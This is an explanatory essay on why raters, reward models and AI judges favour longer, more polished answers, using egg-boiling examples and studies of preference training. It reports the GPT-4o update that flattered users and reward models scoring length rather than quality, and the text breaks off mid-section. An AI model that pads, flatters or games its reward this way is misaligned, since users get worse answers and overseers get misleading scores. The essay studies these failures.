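# Length and polish as signs of quality in AI answers

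## How ratings shape an AI assistant's answers

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude starts out as a language model, a program that learns to write text from a vast amount of existing text. Its developer then trains it further to answer people's requests, and much of this training uses ratings. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and adjusts the assistant to write more answers like the ones people picked.

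Human raters and automated judges tend to prefer longer, more neatly formatted answers, and assistants trained on their choices tend to shift toward that style. Researchers disagree about why. Longer answers often do contain more information, but they can also just look as if they do, and a rater in a hurry may not check.

Length means the number of words or tokens in the answer that the user sees. It excludes the hidden reasoning that many current models write before they answer, which can be long. Polish covers formatting, fluent wording, a confident tone and the appearance of being well sourced, as distinct from what the answer says. Padding is any wording that one could delete without the user losing anything useful. Quality is how well an answer serves the user's purpose, so the same text can be good for one person and poor for another.

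### One question, four answers

An AI assistant can answer the question "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" in ten words.

> Lower it into boiling water and cook for six minutes.

For many people that is enough. The useful answer goes on to the conditions that change the time:

> A medium egg straight from the fridge takes six minutes in boiling water. A small egg takes half a minute less, and a large one half a minute more. If the egg is at room temperature, it takes a minute less. Eggs take longer high in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature.

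The six minutes come from Di Lorenzo, Romano and colleagues, in *Periodic cooking of eggs* (2025), who boiled their soft eggs for six minutes and their hard ones for twelve. The adjustments come from Williams, in *The science of boiling an egg*, who worked out a formula for how fast heat moves into an egg. (Williams's own times run shorter, at four and a half minutes for a medium egg from the fridge. The formula stops the clock when the edge of the yolk reaches about 63 °C.)

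The padded answer is exactly as long as the useful one, at sixty-two words:

> Great question! Getting a soft yolk is all about timing, and the right boiling time really makes all the difference. To boil an egg for a soft yolk, simply lower it into boiling water and cook for six minutes. After six minutes of boiling, your egg will have the soft yolk you are looking for. Enjoy your delicious, perfectly cooked soft-boiled egg!

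Strike out fifty-two of those words and the short answer remains, word for word. The formatted answer puts the padded text under headings and sets some of it in bold:

> **THE SECRET TO A SOFT YOLK**
>
> Great question! Getting a soft yolk is **all about timing**, and the right boiling time really makes all the difference.
>
> **HOW LONG TO BOIL IT**
>
> To boil an egg for a soft yolk, simply lower it into boiling water and cook for **six minutes**.
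>
> **WHAT YOU WILL GET**
>
> After six minutes of boiling, your egg will have the soft yolk you are looking for. Enjoy your **delicious, perfectly cooked** soft-boiled egg!

A cook learns nothing more from the formatted answer than from the short one, though the bold type makes "six minutes" quicker to find in the longer text. What counts as padding depends on who is asking. Somebody at sea level doesn't need the sentence about mountains, but it matters to a camper at 2,000 metres, where Williams calculates that eggs as cold as the air take about 50% longer to cook.

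### From picks to scores

A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt (the text a user typed) is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used such comparisons to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about forty contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yielded between six comparisons (for four answers) and thirty-six (for nine). The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

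To get from wins and losses to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns every answer a score and makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Here e is the constant 2.718. If the useful egg answer has a score of 3 and the short one a score of 1, the formula gives about an 88 per cent chance that a rater picks the useful answer. Scores of 13 and 11 would give the same chance, because the difference is still 2. Comparisons can therefore determine only the gaps between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, points out. A large gap implies that raters would probably pick the higher-scoring answer, but both answers might still be bad.

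Raters cannot read every answer an assistant might write, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as the answer's score. During training it scores both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability for the answer the rater picked. Training then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability. With the scores above, the error is 0.13 if the rater picked the useful egg answer and 2.13 if the rater picked the short one, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

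Developers still use this method. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a more recent family of reasoning models, reports training a reward model on human comparisons with the same formula. It calls the resulting score a proxy metric for quality, meaning a measurable stand-in for what the developers actually want.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of the raters who had supplied the training data about 72 per cent of the time, and those of other raters about 70 per cent of the time. The reward models were therefore roughly as good at predicting a rater's choice as another rater was. That accuracy is respectable, but it only measures how well the models predict choices. The comparisons used for training record which answer a rater preferred but not why, so a reward model learns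 to score whatever features of the text go along with being preferred, and if headings are among them, adding headings will raise the score.

### Training towards the score

Preference training adjusts the assistant itself so that its answers score higher with raters or with a reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cycle. The developers give the model a prompt and have it write responses. They rate the responses according to a set of reward signals, then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. They repeat this with other prompts.

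Suppose an assistant answers the egg question several times, giving both the short answer and the formatted one, and the reward model scores the formatted one higher. After the update, the assistant is slightly more likely to use headings and bold type when it answers the egg question. It may well be slightly more likely to use them for a question about rice too, since the same model answers both. Each update has a tiny effect, but training consists of a great many updates.

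Developers usually limit how far training can move the assistant from the model they started with. Ouyang and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, which grew as the assistant's word choices moved away from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the assistant from producing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. It does not check whether a high-scoring answer is good, and nothing in the training process requires anyone to test the answer in practice. The worry is that scores will rise without the answers getting better, an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once somebody optimises it.

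In an early experiment described in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small open model against a reward model built from human comparisons of answers to general questions. Its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. Developers can also make answers shorter. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default.

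### Who does the judging

The judge may be a paid rater, a user or another model, and each is in a different position to notice padding.

Paid raters judged answers for InstructGPT, and developers still employ them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Paid raters can take time and follow written instructions. But they did not ask the question and have only the prompt to go on, so they may misjudge what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a rater judging an answer about boiling an egg has to guess whether the user would welcome a sentence about altitude.

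The instructions these raters received for the final evaluations did address length. The criteria for a helpful answer included not being "overly long or rambling" and not repeating information from the question. A rater who applied these strictly would reject the padded egg answer. Yet the same paper lists long, hedging answers to simple questions among the mistakes InstructGPT still made. The paper does not establish whether the raters overlooked the advice when they read actual answers, the reward model failed to learn it, or the long answers were preferred for other reasons.

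Even a careful rater's judgement is an opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, contrasts preference data with the labels in a mathematical dataset, noting that people judge under time pressure and from ambiguous prompts, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. It adds that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A confident tone is part of polish, so this is one way polish could earn a score that the content does not deserve.

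Users also rate answers, often with a single click. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), chats may be used for training when a user sends feedback through the thumbs buttons. Users have an advantage over paid raters because they know what the question was for, but most probably click before they have acted on the answer.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in training. The updated model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had likely amplified the shift. The small group of users who tried the update before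 launch had seemed to like it. The episode concerned flattery rather than length, but the mechanism is the same, in that users' ratings had rewarded something the developer later decided it did not want.

Users also help rank finished assistants by voting on their answers. On the public website Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. The site then ranks the models by applying the Bradley–Terry statistical model to the votes, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. A developer who wants a high rank has a reason to build models that give the kinds of answers voters prefer.

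The third kind of judge is another language model. *MatrixReward* (2026) used a model with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to supply the reward for training a smaller one with 8 billion. The smaller model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the larger one judged them using checklists written by a third model. This is much cheaper than paying people, and a checklist could in principle give a point for a useful detail, such as egg size, and none for "Great question!" But the judge has learned from text and ratings that people produced, so it may reward padding as they do.

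### Two explanations for the same picks

Suppose one rater prefers the useful egg answer to the short one, and a second rater prefers the padded answer to the short one. Both have chosen a sixty-two-word answer over a ten-word one. A table that records only the lengths and the winners will have the same entry for both comparisons, although the first rater rewarded information and the second rewarded the appearance of it.

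A reward model receives the full text of each answer, so it could learn to tell informative answers from merely long ones. Whether it does depends on the comparisons it is trained on. If most of the long answers in the data are also the informative ones, "longer is better" will predict the raters' picks quite well, and it is an easier pattern to learn than "mentions the conditions that matter". Singhal and colleagues wrote that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, because longer answers may be more informative, but that training may also be exploiting a shallow correlation.

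One claim is that raters reward longer answers because these are more informative, and the opposing claim is that these only look more informative. Under the first claim, preference training teaches an assistant to cover details that affect the answer, such as whether an egg to be boiled came out of the fridge, while under the second it teaches the assistant to add padding, such as praise for the cook. Both claims could be true for different raters or different questions, in which case the dispute is about how often each one holds. A count of how often the longer answer wins is equally consistent with either claim, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

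## When a preference for length is a bias and when it is not

Somebody who picks the longer of two answers about eggs may have a good reason. The extra words might add useful information, suggest that the writer knows about eggs, or be pleasant to read. The preference is plainly a bias only when the extra words just make the answer look better than it is. But the same words can have several of these effects at once, even on one reader.

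### Four roles for extra words

The useful egg answer includes the fact that a large egg needs another half minute, and a cook who prefers the answer for that reason has judged it correctly.

A cook at sea level with a medium egg from the fridge needs none of the adjustments, so the short answer would produce the same egg. The longer one may still deserve more trust, because somebody who knows about egg sizes and altitude probably knows the basic time too. Here the extra words are evidence of knowledge or care, though the evidence may be weak, since a language model can write a plausible sentence about mountains and still get the six minutes wrong.

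Some people like extra words for their own sake. The padded answer opens with a compliment and closes by wishing the reader a good breakfast, and a person can enjoy both while knowing that they add no advice.

Finally, extra words can sway a judgement without adding any value. A rater in a hurry sees five sentences next to one, assumes the five contain more information, and picks them. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a paper on training reward models, suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality. Without the fifty-two surplus words, this rater would probably want to change the vote.

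Polish can play the same roles as length. Bold type helps a cook find "six minutes", and tidy headings may be a sign of a careful writer or just look nice. But the heading "THE SECRET TO A SOFT YOLK" is misleading, because there is no secret.

A rater has a proxy bias if they prefer answers with some feature even when the answers are equally good, and would not endorse that preference on reflection. The cook who wants the large-egg adjustment and the reader who knowingly enjoys the chat do not have this bias. Raters who treat length as a sign of knowledge are harder to classify. Like the hurried rater, they are guessing at something they can't see, and whether the guess is reasonable depends on how often longer answers are better.

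### Judging a hidden quality by visible signs

The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised the lens model to describe this kind of guess. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, illustrate it with a tourist in Manhattan estimating the heights of skyscrapers. The tourist can't measure a building but can count its floors and compare it with its neighbours. These visible signs are called cues, and together they are the lens through which the tourist judges the building's height.

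In Brunswik's model, a cue's ecological validity is how closely it tracks the hidden quality, its utilisation is how much weight a judge gives it, and the judge's achievement is how closely the judgements match the truth. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the model to AI assistants, whose readers can't observe informativeness directly and infer it from the cues in an answer.

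On this account, length is a valid cue if the longer answers a rater sees tend to be better. Its validity therefore depends on the whole set of answers. Length might be a good guide to quality among answers by professional cooks but useless among answers by an assistant that has learned to pad.

The model also has a mathematical form. Researchers fit one equation that predicts the true quality from the cues and another that predicts the judge's verdicts from the same cues. If the errors of the two equations are unrelated, then

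achievement = matching × predictability × consistency

Matching is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, so it is high when the judge weights the cues correctly. Predictability measures how well the cues predict quality, and consistency measures how reliably the judge applies the same weights. Suppose the visible features of answers about eggs predict their quality with a correlation of 0.5. A rater who weights those features perfectly and with complete consistency will have an achievement of only 0.5. This rater will sometimes choose a worthless long answer over a good short one, but is not biased. If an equally consistent rater gives length so much weight that matching falls to 0.6, achievement falls to 0.3. Since both raters sometimes choose badly, we can't tell from one bad choice which of them made it.

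Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the model from perception to clinical judgement in 1955. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe two studies by his students. Todd asked ten clinicians to judge the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots, then compared the judgements with the patients' IQ scores. The median correlation was 0.47. Todd needed the IQ scores to establish that some clinicians relied on invalid cues and others neglected valid ones. Herring asked clinicians to judge how patients had responded to surgical anaesthesia. He had no independent measure of the response, so he could compare the clinicians only with one another.

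Researchers who use preference comparisons are in Herring's position. They can use the text of the answers and the raters' picks to estimate how much weight raters put on length, but they need a separate measure of quality to find out whether length deserves that weight.

A judge can also give a valid cue too much weight. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, analyzes simulated scores for polite requests. The phrases that make a request polite also make it longer, so length and quality go together. In the simulated data, length correlated 0.38 with the human raters' scores and 0.56 with the language models' scores, and the tutorial treats the excess as bias. That is sensible if the human raters gave length about the right weight, but whether they do so for AI answers is disputed.

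Length bias can also favour shorter texts. *Penalizing Length* (2025), a paper on automatic translation scoring, defines length bias as the average predicted score at a given length minus the true quality. The scorer overrates texts of that length if the result is positive and underrates them if it is negative.

### Mediators and confounders

Countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates, but probably because rich countries have more of both. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use this example to warn against reading causes into the correlation between length and reward. National wealth here is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things rise together although neither affects the other. The writer's knowledge could do the same for egg answers:

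> the writer knows about eggs → more words
>
> the writer knows about eggs → the right cooking time → the rater prefers the answer

No arrow runs from the words to the preference. Longer answers would win more often even if raters took no notice of length.

A correlation between length and score does not by itself show a bias, because the longer answers may be more helpful. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early causal account of length bias, plotted the scores that a reward model gave to 4,000 answers against their lengths and found a strong correlation. It concluded too quickly that this contradicted human intent, because length alone should not determine how helpful an answer is.

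A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from a cause to its effect and passes some of the effect along. Suppose a writer adds the conditions about egg size and altitude to the short answer:

> adding the conditions → more words → the rater prefers the answer
>
> adding the conditions → useful advice → the rater prefers the answer

An answer's content can affect a rater's preference directly or through the answer's length. If the whole effect is direct, the content causes both the extra words and the preference, and length is a harmless by-product. If some of the effect passes through length, the rater is responding to length itself, and may be doing so for any of the reasons people like more words.

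Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied an automated test in which a language model compares each assistant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They used a statistical correction to estimate what the verdicts would be if both answers had the same length. They describe features such as length as "undesirable mediators", but elsewhere in the paper they call length a confounder. The right label depends on the question. Length is a mediator when the question is how added content helps an answer win, but when the question is whether length itself helps, content is a confounder because it affects both the length and the verdict.

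Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that length contributes directly to quality through comprehensiveness, and that it also carries the effects of hedging and flattery. If so, not everything that passes through length is "undesirable", and removing all of it would remove some good with the bad.

An experiment in *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a preference for length is a bias. The researchers switched off a pattern associated with empathy inside one of Google's Gemma models. An automated judge then scored the model's answers 0.40 points lower for understanding other people's feelings. When the researchers adjusted for length and prompt, the drop shrank to 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the drop was therefore linked to the answers being shorter. The judge may have penalized brevity itself,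 or the missing words may have been the empathetic ones, and the adjustment would give the same number either way.

### The argument for bias

The argument that part of the preference for length is a bias has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Raters prefer longer answers.
2. At fixed information, extra words are worth nothing.
3. The preference for longer answers persists at fixed information.
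4. So part of the preference is bias.

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, but the raters who choose them may not actually prefer them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that many ratings reflect no settled opinion. People asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. They also choose differently depending on whether a surgeon quotes 90 per cent survival or 10 per cent mortality. Even raters with firm opinions may take "helpful" to mean informative in one case and emotionally supportive in another. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people may have no preference between routine factual answers, yet raters still have to choose one.

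This is a good objection to treating every vote as a considered preference, but a weaker one to the claim that length affects votes. Raters with no opinion who picked at random would choose the shorter answer half the time, so if they favor longer answers, something is still influencing them. If that influence is how the answer looks, the case for bias is stronger.

The claim that extra words have no value when they add no information is easier to challenge, because repetition and examples can help people learn. "If the egg goes in at 8:00, take it out at 8:06" adds no information to the instruction to boil an egg for six minutes, but it may help a child who is cooking alone for the first time. A reminder at the end of a long recipe also adds no information, but it might prevent a mistake.

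Defenders of the argument can reply that a helpful repetition isn't padding, since the user would lose something useful without it. They can then count anything in the text that helps the user as information. This makes the premise true by definition, but it makes the next one much harder to test. Researchers can check fairly easily whether two answers state the same facts, but it is harder to check whether they help a particular user equally. The conclusion also doesn't follow if "information" means facts when researchers run the experiment and helpfulness when they interpret it.

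Even the narrow meaning is hard to apply. Kim and colleagues treat two answers as having the same content if they convey the same meaning, even if they differ in tone, redundancy or structure. They lengthen an answer by inserting filler, reusing sentences or changing the format, then use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. By this standard the short and padded egg answers have the same content, but the padded one is also much friendlier. A rater who picks it may be choosing it for its warmth, and would perhaps have been just as happy with a short, friendly answer such as "Six minutes in boiling water. Enjoy!"

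Lamparth and colleagues define more exactly when length is worthless. They call a feature spurious if average true quality does not change with it among answers that match in every other measured feature. The result depends on which features researchers measure. If nobody counted the useful facts, length will appear to add the quality that those facts add. Some features also can't vary freely. A ten-word answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks, so at very short lengths there may be no matching answer to compare. Lamparth and colleagues point out that more preference data would not remove the problem, because many different reward functions can explain the same set of choices.

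The premise can still be tested. For short factual questions, a careful editor can keep the information close enough to constant for a meaningful comparison, and the padded egg answer is an easy case. This is much harder for an essay or a piece of advice, where the wording is often part of the meaning.

### Taste and error

If all three premises hold, raters prefer words that add nothing useful. The conclusion also requires that this preference be a mistake, and it may not be one, because people may want things that are of no use to them.

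*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) contrasts a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla with a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. No one has grounds to object to the child's choice, which expresses a taste. Workers in surveys rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so the worker's choice probably reflects a mistaken belief about risk as well as what she wants.

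A rater who picks the padded answer because it seems to contain more advice resembles the worker, while one who knows it doesn't but picks it because they like the company resembles the child.

Beshears and colleagues also mention people who buy Coke although they prefer Pepsi in blind tastings. They suggest the purchase might not be a problem if drinking from a Coke bottle makes these people happy. Someone who likes headings and bold type could make the same defence, but it fails if the formatting has persuaded them that the answer is more accurate.

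Economists disagree about how far choices can be sorted into mistakes and real preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that a household has made a mistake if it pays more than it needed to for the same energy, because prices give an objective ranking. They see no such ranking between an apple and a Mars bar. In one experiment they discuss, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when they already owned it and $3.12 when they were choosing between the mug and money. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is wrong. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that asking what a person would choose with perfect reasoning means imagining a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

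The objection that people may have no single true preference is reasonable for warmth and chattiness, since someone might want a chatty answer at breakfast and a terse one at work. It is much weaker when a rater thinks a padded answer says more than a short one. That belief is false whatever the rater's tastes, and anyone can check it by comparing the points each answer makes.

A rater's preference may change later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by whether the person still supports it afterwards, and acknowledges that the result depends on when the person is asked. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people say they want accuracy but in the moment reward whatever feels right. If so, some votes are errors by the raters' own standards, and calling them errors doesn't require a theory of what people ought to want.

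A paid rater may enjoy padding and still endorse that preference on reflection, in which case they aren't mistaken about their own tastes. But the assistant will go on to answer other people, some of them in the middle of cooking, and the padding the rater likes makes the answer worse for them.

### Experiments that could settle the premises

Researchers can test whether people prefer longer answers by having the same person rate several answers to the same prompt. In the data set that Chen and colleagues analysed, up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues would also check whether the ratings reflect a stable preference by showing raters some of the same answers again weeks later, with the question reworded or the order swapped. If raters still favoured longer answers, that would count as a preference,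 though it might be a preference for their content rather than their length.

Testing whether extra words help when the information stays the same requires measuring their effect on readers, which ratings don't do. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) compared short, medium and long answers by whether participants accepted the correct ones and rejected the wrong ones. The same measure could test whether extra words help if the answers contained the same facts at every length. For learners, one group could get a bare rule and another the rule with an example, and both would take a test later. If the extra words don't help, the groups should do equally well. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), a study of memory aids, separates what learners say helps them from what actually does, and an experiment on repetition would need to do the same.

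To test whether the preference for length persists when the information stays the same, researchers have to edit answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) collected human and model judgements of answers with controlled changes to a suspect feature. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), on automated scoring of companies' climate reports, doubled the length of each text by repeating it in full. Repetition certainly adds no information, but hardly anyone pads that way, and a judge who dislikes an obvious copy might still prefer an answer that opens with "Great question!" Kim and colleagues instead rewrite one of two answers at several lengths, keeping its meaning the same. If the reward model reverses its original choice in more than half of the new comparisons, they flag the pair as biased. A version with human judges would compare the short egg answer with the padded one, and include a brief,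 friendly answer to separate the effect of length from that of warmth.

Distinguishing tastes from errors takes a different experiment. Beshears and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the choices experienced people make. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that the early fees were mistakes rather than payment for a service they wanted. Researchers could likewise follow users of an assistant for several months. A liking for padding would look like an error if it faded as users acted on the answers, and more like a taste if it lasted.

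A quicker method is to show raters both egg answers side by side, mark the instructions that appear in both, and ask them again which answer they would rather have received. This is fairer than labeling the extra words "padding", which would influence their choice.

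## How much of the preference for longer answers is a preference for information

GPT-4 chose detailed answers over ordinary ones about two times in three. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges favour longer answers mainly because they contain more information. To test this, they needed a measure of information that does not rely on the judge's verdict.

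### Splitting quality in two

Hu and colleagues split the quality a judge sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the chance that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and politeness, but not on length, since an insult can be short or long. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. In a 2024 version of the paper, they added the two to get quality, but in the published version they claim only that quality depends on both.

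The instructions came from AlpacaEval, the automated test that Dubois and colleagues had studied. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to each instruction, then wrote others with extra directions. The same model then compared each new answer with the ordinary one, so an answer of ordinary quality should win 50 per cent of the time.

GPT-4's answers averaged 112 words and won 16.0 per cent of comparisons when it was told to be concise, and averaged 488 words and won 66.3 per cent when it was told to cover everything. Its ordinary answers averaged 373 words. On five other sets of prompts, detailed answers won between 56 and 77 per cent of comparisons and concise ones between 9 and 22 per cent.

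To test desirability, Hu and colleagues asked for answers with a specific fault and regenerated them until their length and measured information matched those of the ordinary answers. Illogical answers won 3.0 per cent of comparisons, offensive ones 4.2 per cent, biased ones 7.8 per cent and self-contradictory ones 10.6 per cent. Instructions to be logical raised the win rate to 57.1 per cent, and instructions to be relevant raised it to 54.0 per cent. A long answer with bad reasoning is therefore unlikely to win with this judge.

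They also pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row, which added no information. The tripled answer won 13.0 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 clearly doesn't reward every extra word. A much smaller judge, Llama 3 8B, gave the tripled answers a considerably higher win rate. But verbatim repetition, which the doubled climate reports also used, is a poor test of ordinary padding.

The weak point is the comparison of concise and detailed answers, because these differ in both length and information. The argument that the preference is for information therefore depends on how well Hu and colleagues measured information.

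### What the entropy score measures

Their measure is conditional entropy:

entropy of the answer given the prompt = entropy of prompt and answer together − entropy of the prompt

Software turns each prompt and answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The calculation then finds the directions in which the vectors vary, and the share of the total variation that lies in each direction. If the shares are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

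entropy = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 if all the variation lies in one direction, 0.69 if it divides evenly between two, and 1.39 if it divides evenly among four. Varied text therefore scores higher than uniform text. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues describe the measure as the average entropy of each token according to a language model. That is a different quantity, which reflects how hard the next word is to predict.

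Neither version measures whether the text is true or useful. Suppose a language model is given a recipe for soft-boiled eggs up to the words "cook for", and it assigns "six" a probability of one in two and "forty" a probability of one in a thousand. In information theory, "six" then carries one bit of information and "forty" about ten, even though forty minutes is far too long.

The experiments also show that "information mass" includes trivia nobody asked for. Answers full of off-topic trivia had an entropy of 0.58, against 0.57 for the ordinary answers, but won only 9.3 per cent of the time. The low win rate fits Hu and colleagues' theory, because they count irrelevance as low desirability.

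Information mass can also include padding. For one prompt in the data, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of about 600 words to one of about 200, while people preferred the shorter one. Hu and colleagues call the long answer redundant and say GPT-4 chose it because the excessive length raised its information mass. If redundant text can raise information mass, a preference for high information mass is hard to distinguish from a preference for length.

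Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the instructions in five length ranges. GPT-4 judged these answers against its ordinary ones, and people rated samples for redundancy, from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

| Average words | Entropy | Win rate | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% | 1.33 |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% | 1.37 |
| 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% | 1.44 |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% | 1.51 |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% | 1.57 |

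As answers grew from 708 to 913 words, their entropy kept rising but their win rate fell, so even GPT-4's preference for longer answers has a limit. The redundancy ratings are better evidence than the entropy scores that a preference for length is a preference for information, because people found little repetition even in the longest answers. But they rated each answer by itself, and an answer can avoid repetition and still be far longer than the question needs.

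### Counting claims

A more direct method is to count the claims an answer makes. Researchers split the answer into single-point claims, discard pleasantries and duplicates, and check the rest. SAFE, an automated fact-checker, searches the web for each claim and checks whether the results support it (Tannenbaum, 2026, *Answer-Reconstruction Search Density*).

The short egg answer makes two claims, that the egg goes into boiling water and that it stays there for six minutes. The useful answer makes seven:

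1. The egg cooks in boiling water.
2. A medium egg from the fridge takes six minutes.
3. A small egg takes half a minute less.
4. A large egg takes half a minute more.
5. An egg at room temperature takes a minute less.
6. Eggs take longer high in the mountains.
7. Water boils at a lower temperature there.

The padded answer is as long as the useful one but makes the same two claims as the short answer, or three if we count "timing matters", which anyone boiling an egg already knows. The formatted answer adds no claims. A rater who prefers the useful answer to the short one may be responding to its five extra claims, but the padded answer offers at most one.

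Counting claims also has problems. The total depends on how one splits the sentences, since the adjustments for small and large eggs could be a single claim about size. Counting also gives every claim the same weight, so a writer could raise the total by adding an obvious fact, such as that hens lay eggs. For a cook at sea level with a medium egg from the fridge, five of the seven claims make no difference. Dividing the total by length doesn't solve this. The short answer makes a claim every five words and the useful one every nine, but the short answer is no better for somebody with a large egg.

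### Counting searches

Tannenbaum proposes measuring how much searching an answer would save. The measure, called search density, is the smallest number of different web searches needed to find support for a fixed share of the answer's claims, such as 80 per cent. A second measure counts the pages a person would need to read.

Suppose a search for soft-boiled egg times supports the first five claims in the useful answer, and a search about cooking at altitude supports the other two. Eighty per cent of seven is 5.6, so six claims need support. That takes both searches, so the useful answer has a density of two. The short and padded answers both have a density of one. A long answer that keeps repeating one point scores low because repetition never requires another search.

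Running searches for every answer is slow, so Tannenbaum tried a faster substitute on 183 conversations, grouping claims that shared vocabulary. The median conversation contained 11 claims, and three groups were enough to cover 80 per cent of them. The number of groups had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the number of words, so length does indicate how much ground an answer covers, but only loosely. The true relationship may be weaker, because grouping by vocabulary can count a point restated in different words as a new one.

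Tannenbaum tested real searches on only six invented tasks, with a median of 1.5 searches. He also states that search density does not measure correctness or benefit to the user. A false answer can be easy to find online, while a true fact about somebody's village may be almost impossible to find.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* instead estimates how much information a text shares with a separately written one on the same subject, and applies this measure to academic peer reviews. Lengthening a review can raise the score GPT-4o gives it, but the measure is harder to inflate that way.

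### Extra words without extra facts

Claim counts and search density describe only what an answer contains. To study what judges reward, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. Five models judged the pairs and could declare a tie. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a judge with no preference about length would score 0.

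Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. Information alone therefore cannot explain why three of the five judges preferred the longer answers.

In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges, including those that had shown no preference for extra words, picked the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. This suggests that they respond to missing content, although an answer cut short mechanically is easier to spot than one that omits a useful fact.

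Reward models differ just as much. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five of them pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words. The right ones came in a concise version of 171 words and a wordy version of 477. A reward model that judged only correctness would score the right solution higher equally often in both versions.

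An older reward model did no better than chance with the concise solutions but picked the right answer much more often when that answer was wordy, so it seems to have been rewarding length. Several newer models made the opposite mistake and sometimes scored a short wrong solution above a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the curation may have gone too far.

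### When extra information misleads

A preference for information can favor an answer even when the information is false. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the photograph doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and claims that it appears on a bench. People chose the correct answer, but the model chose the invented name, even though it replied that the name wasn't visible when Zou and colleagues asked it the question directly.

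To find out how common this is, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture or considering which answer was correct. People given the same task agreed with 91 per cent of its labels in a sample of 100 pairs. The researchers then measured how often various judges agreed with the human choice.
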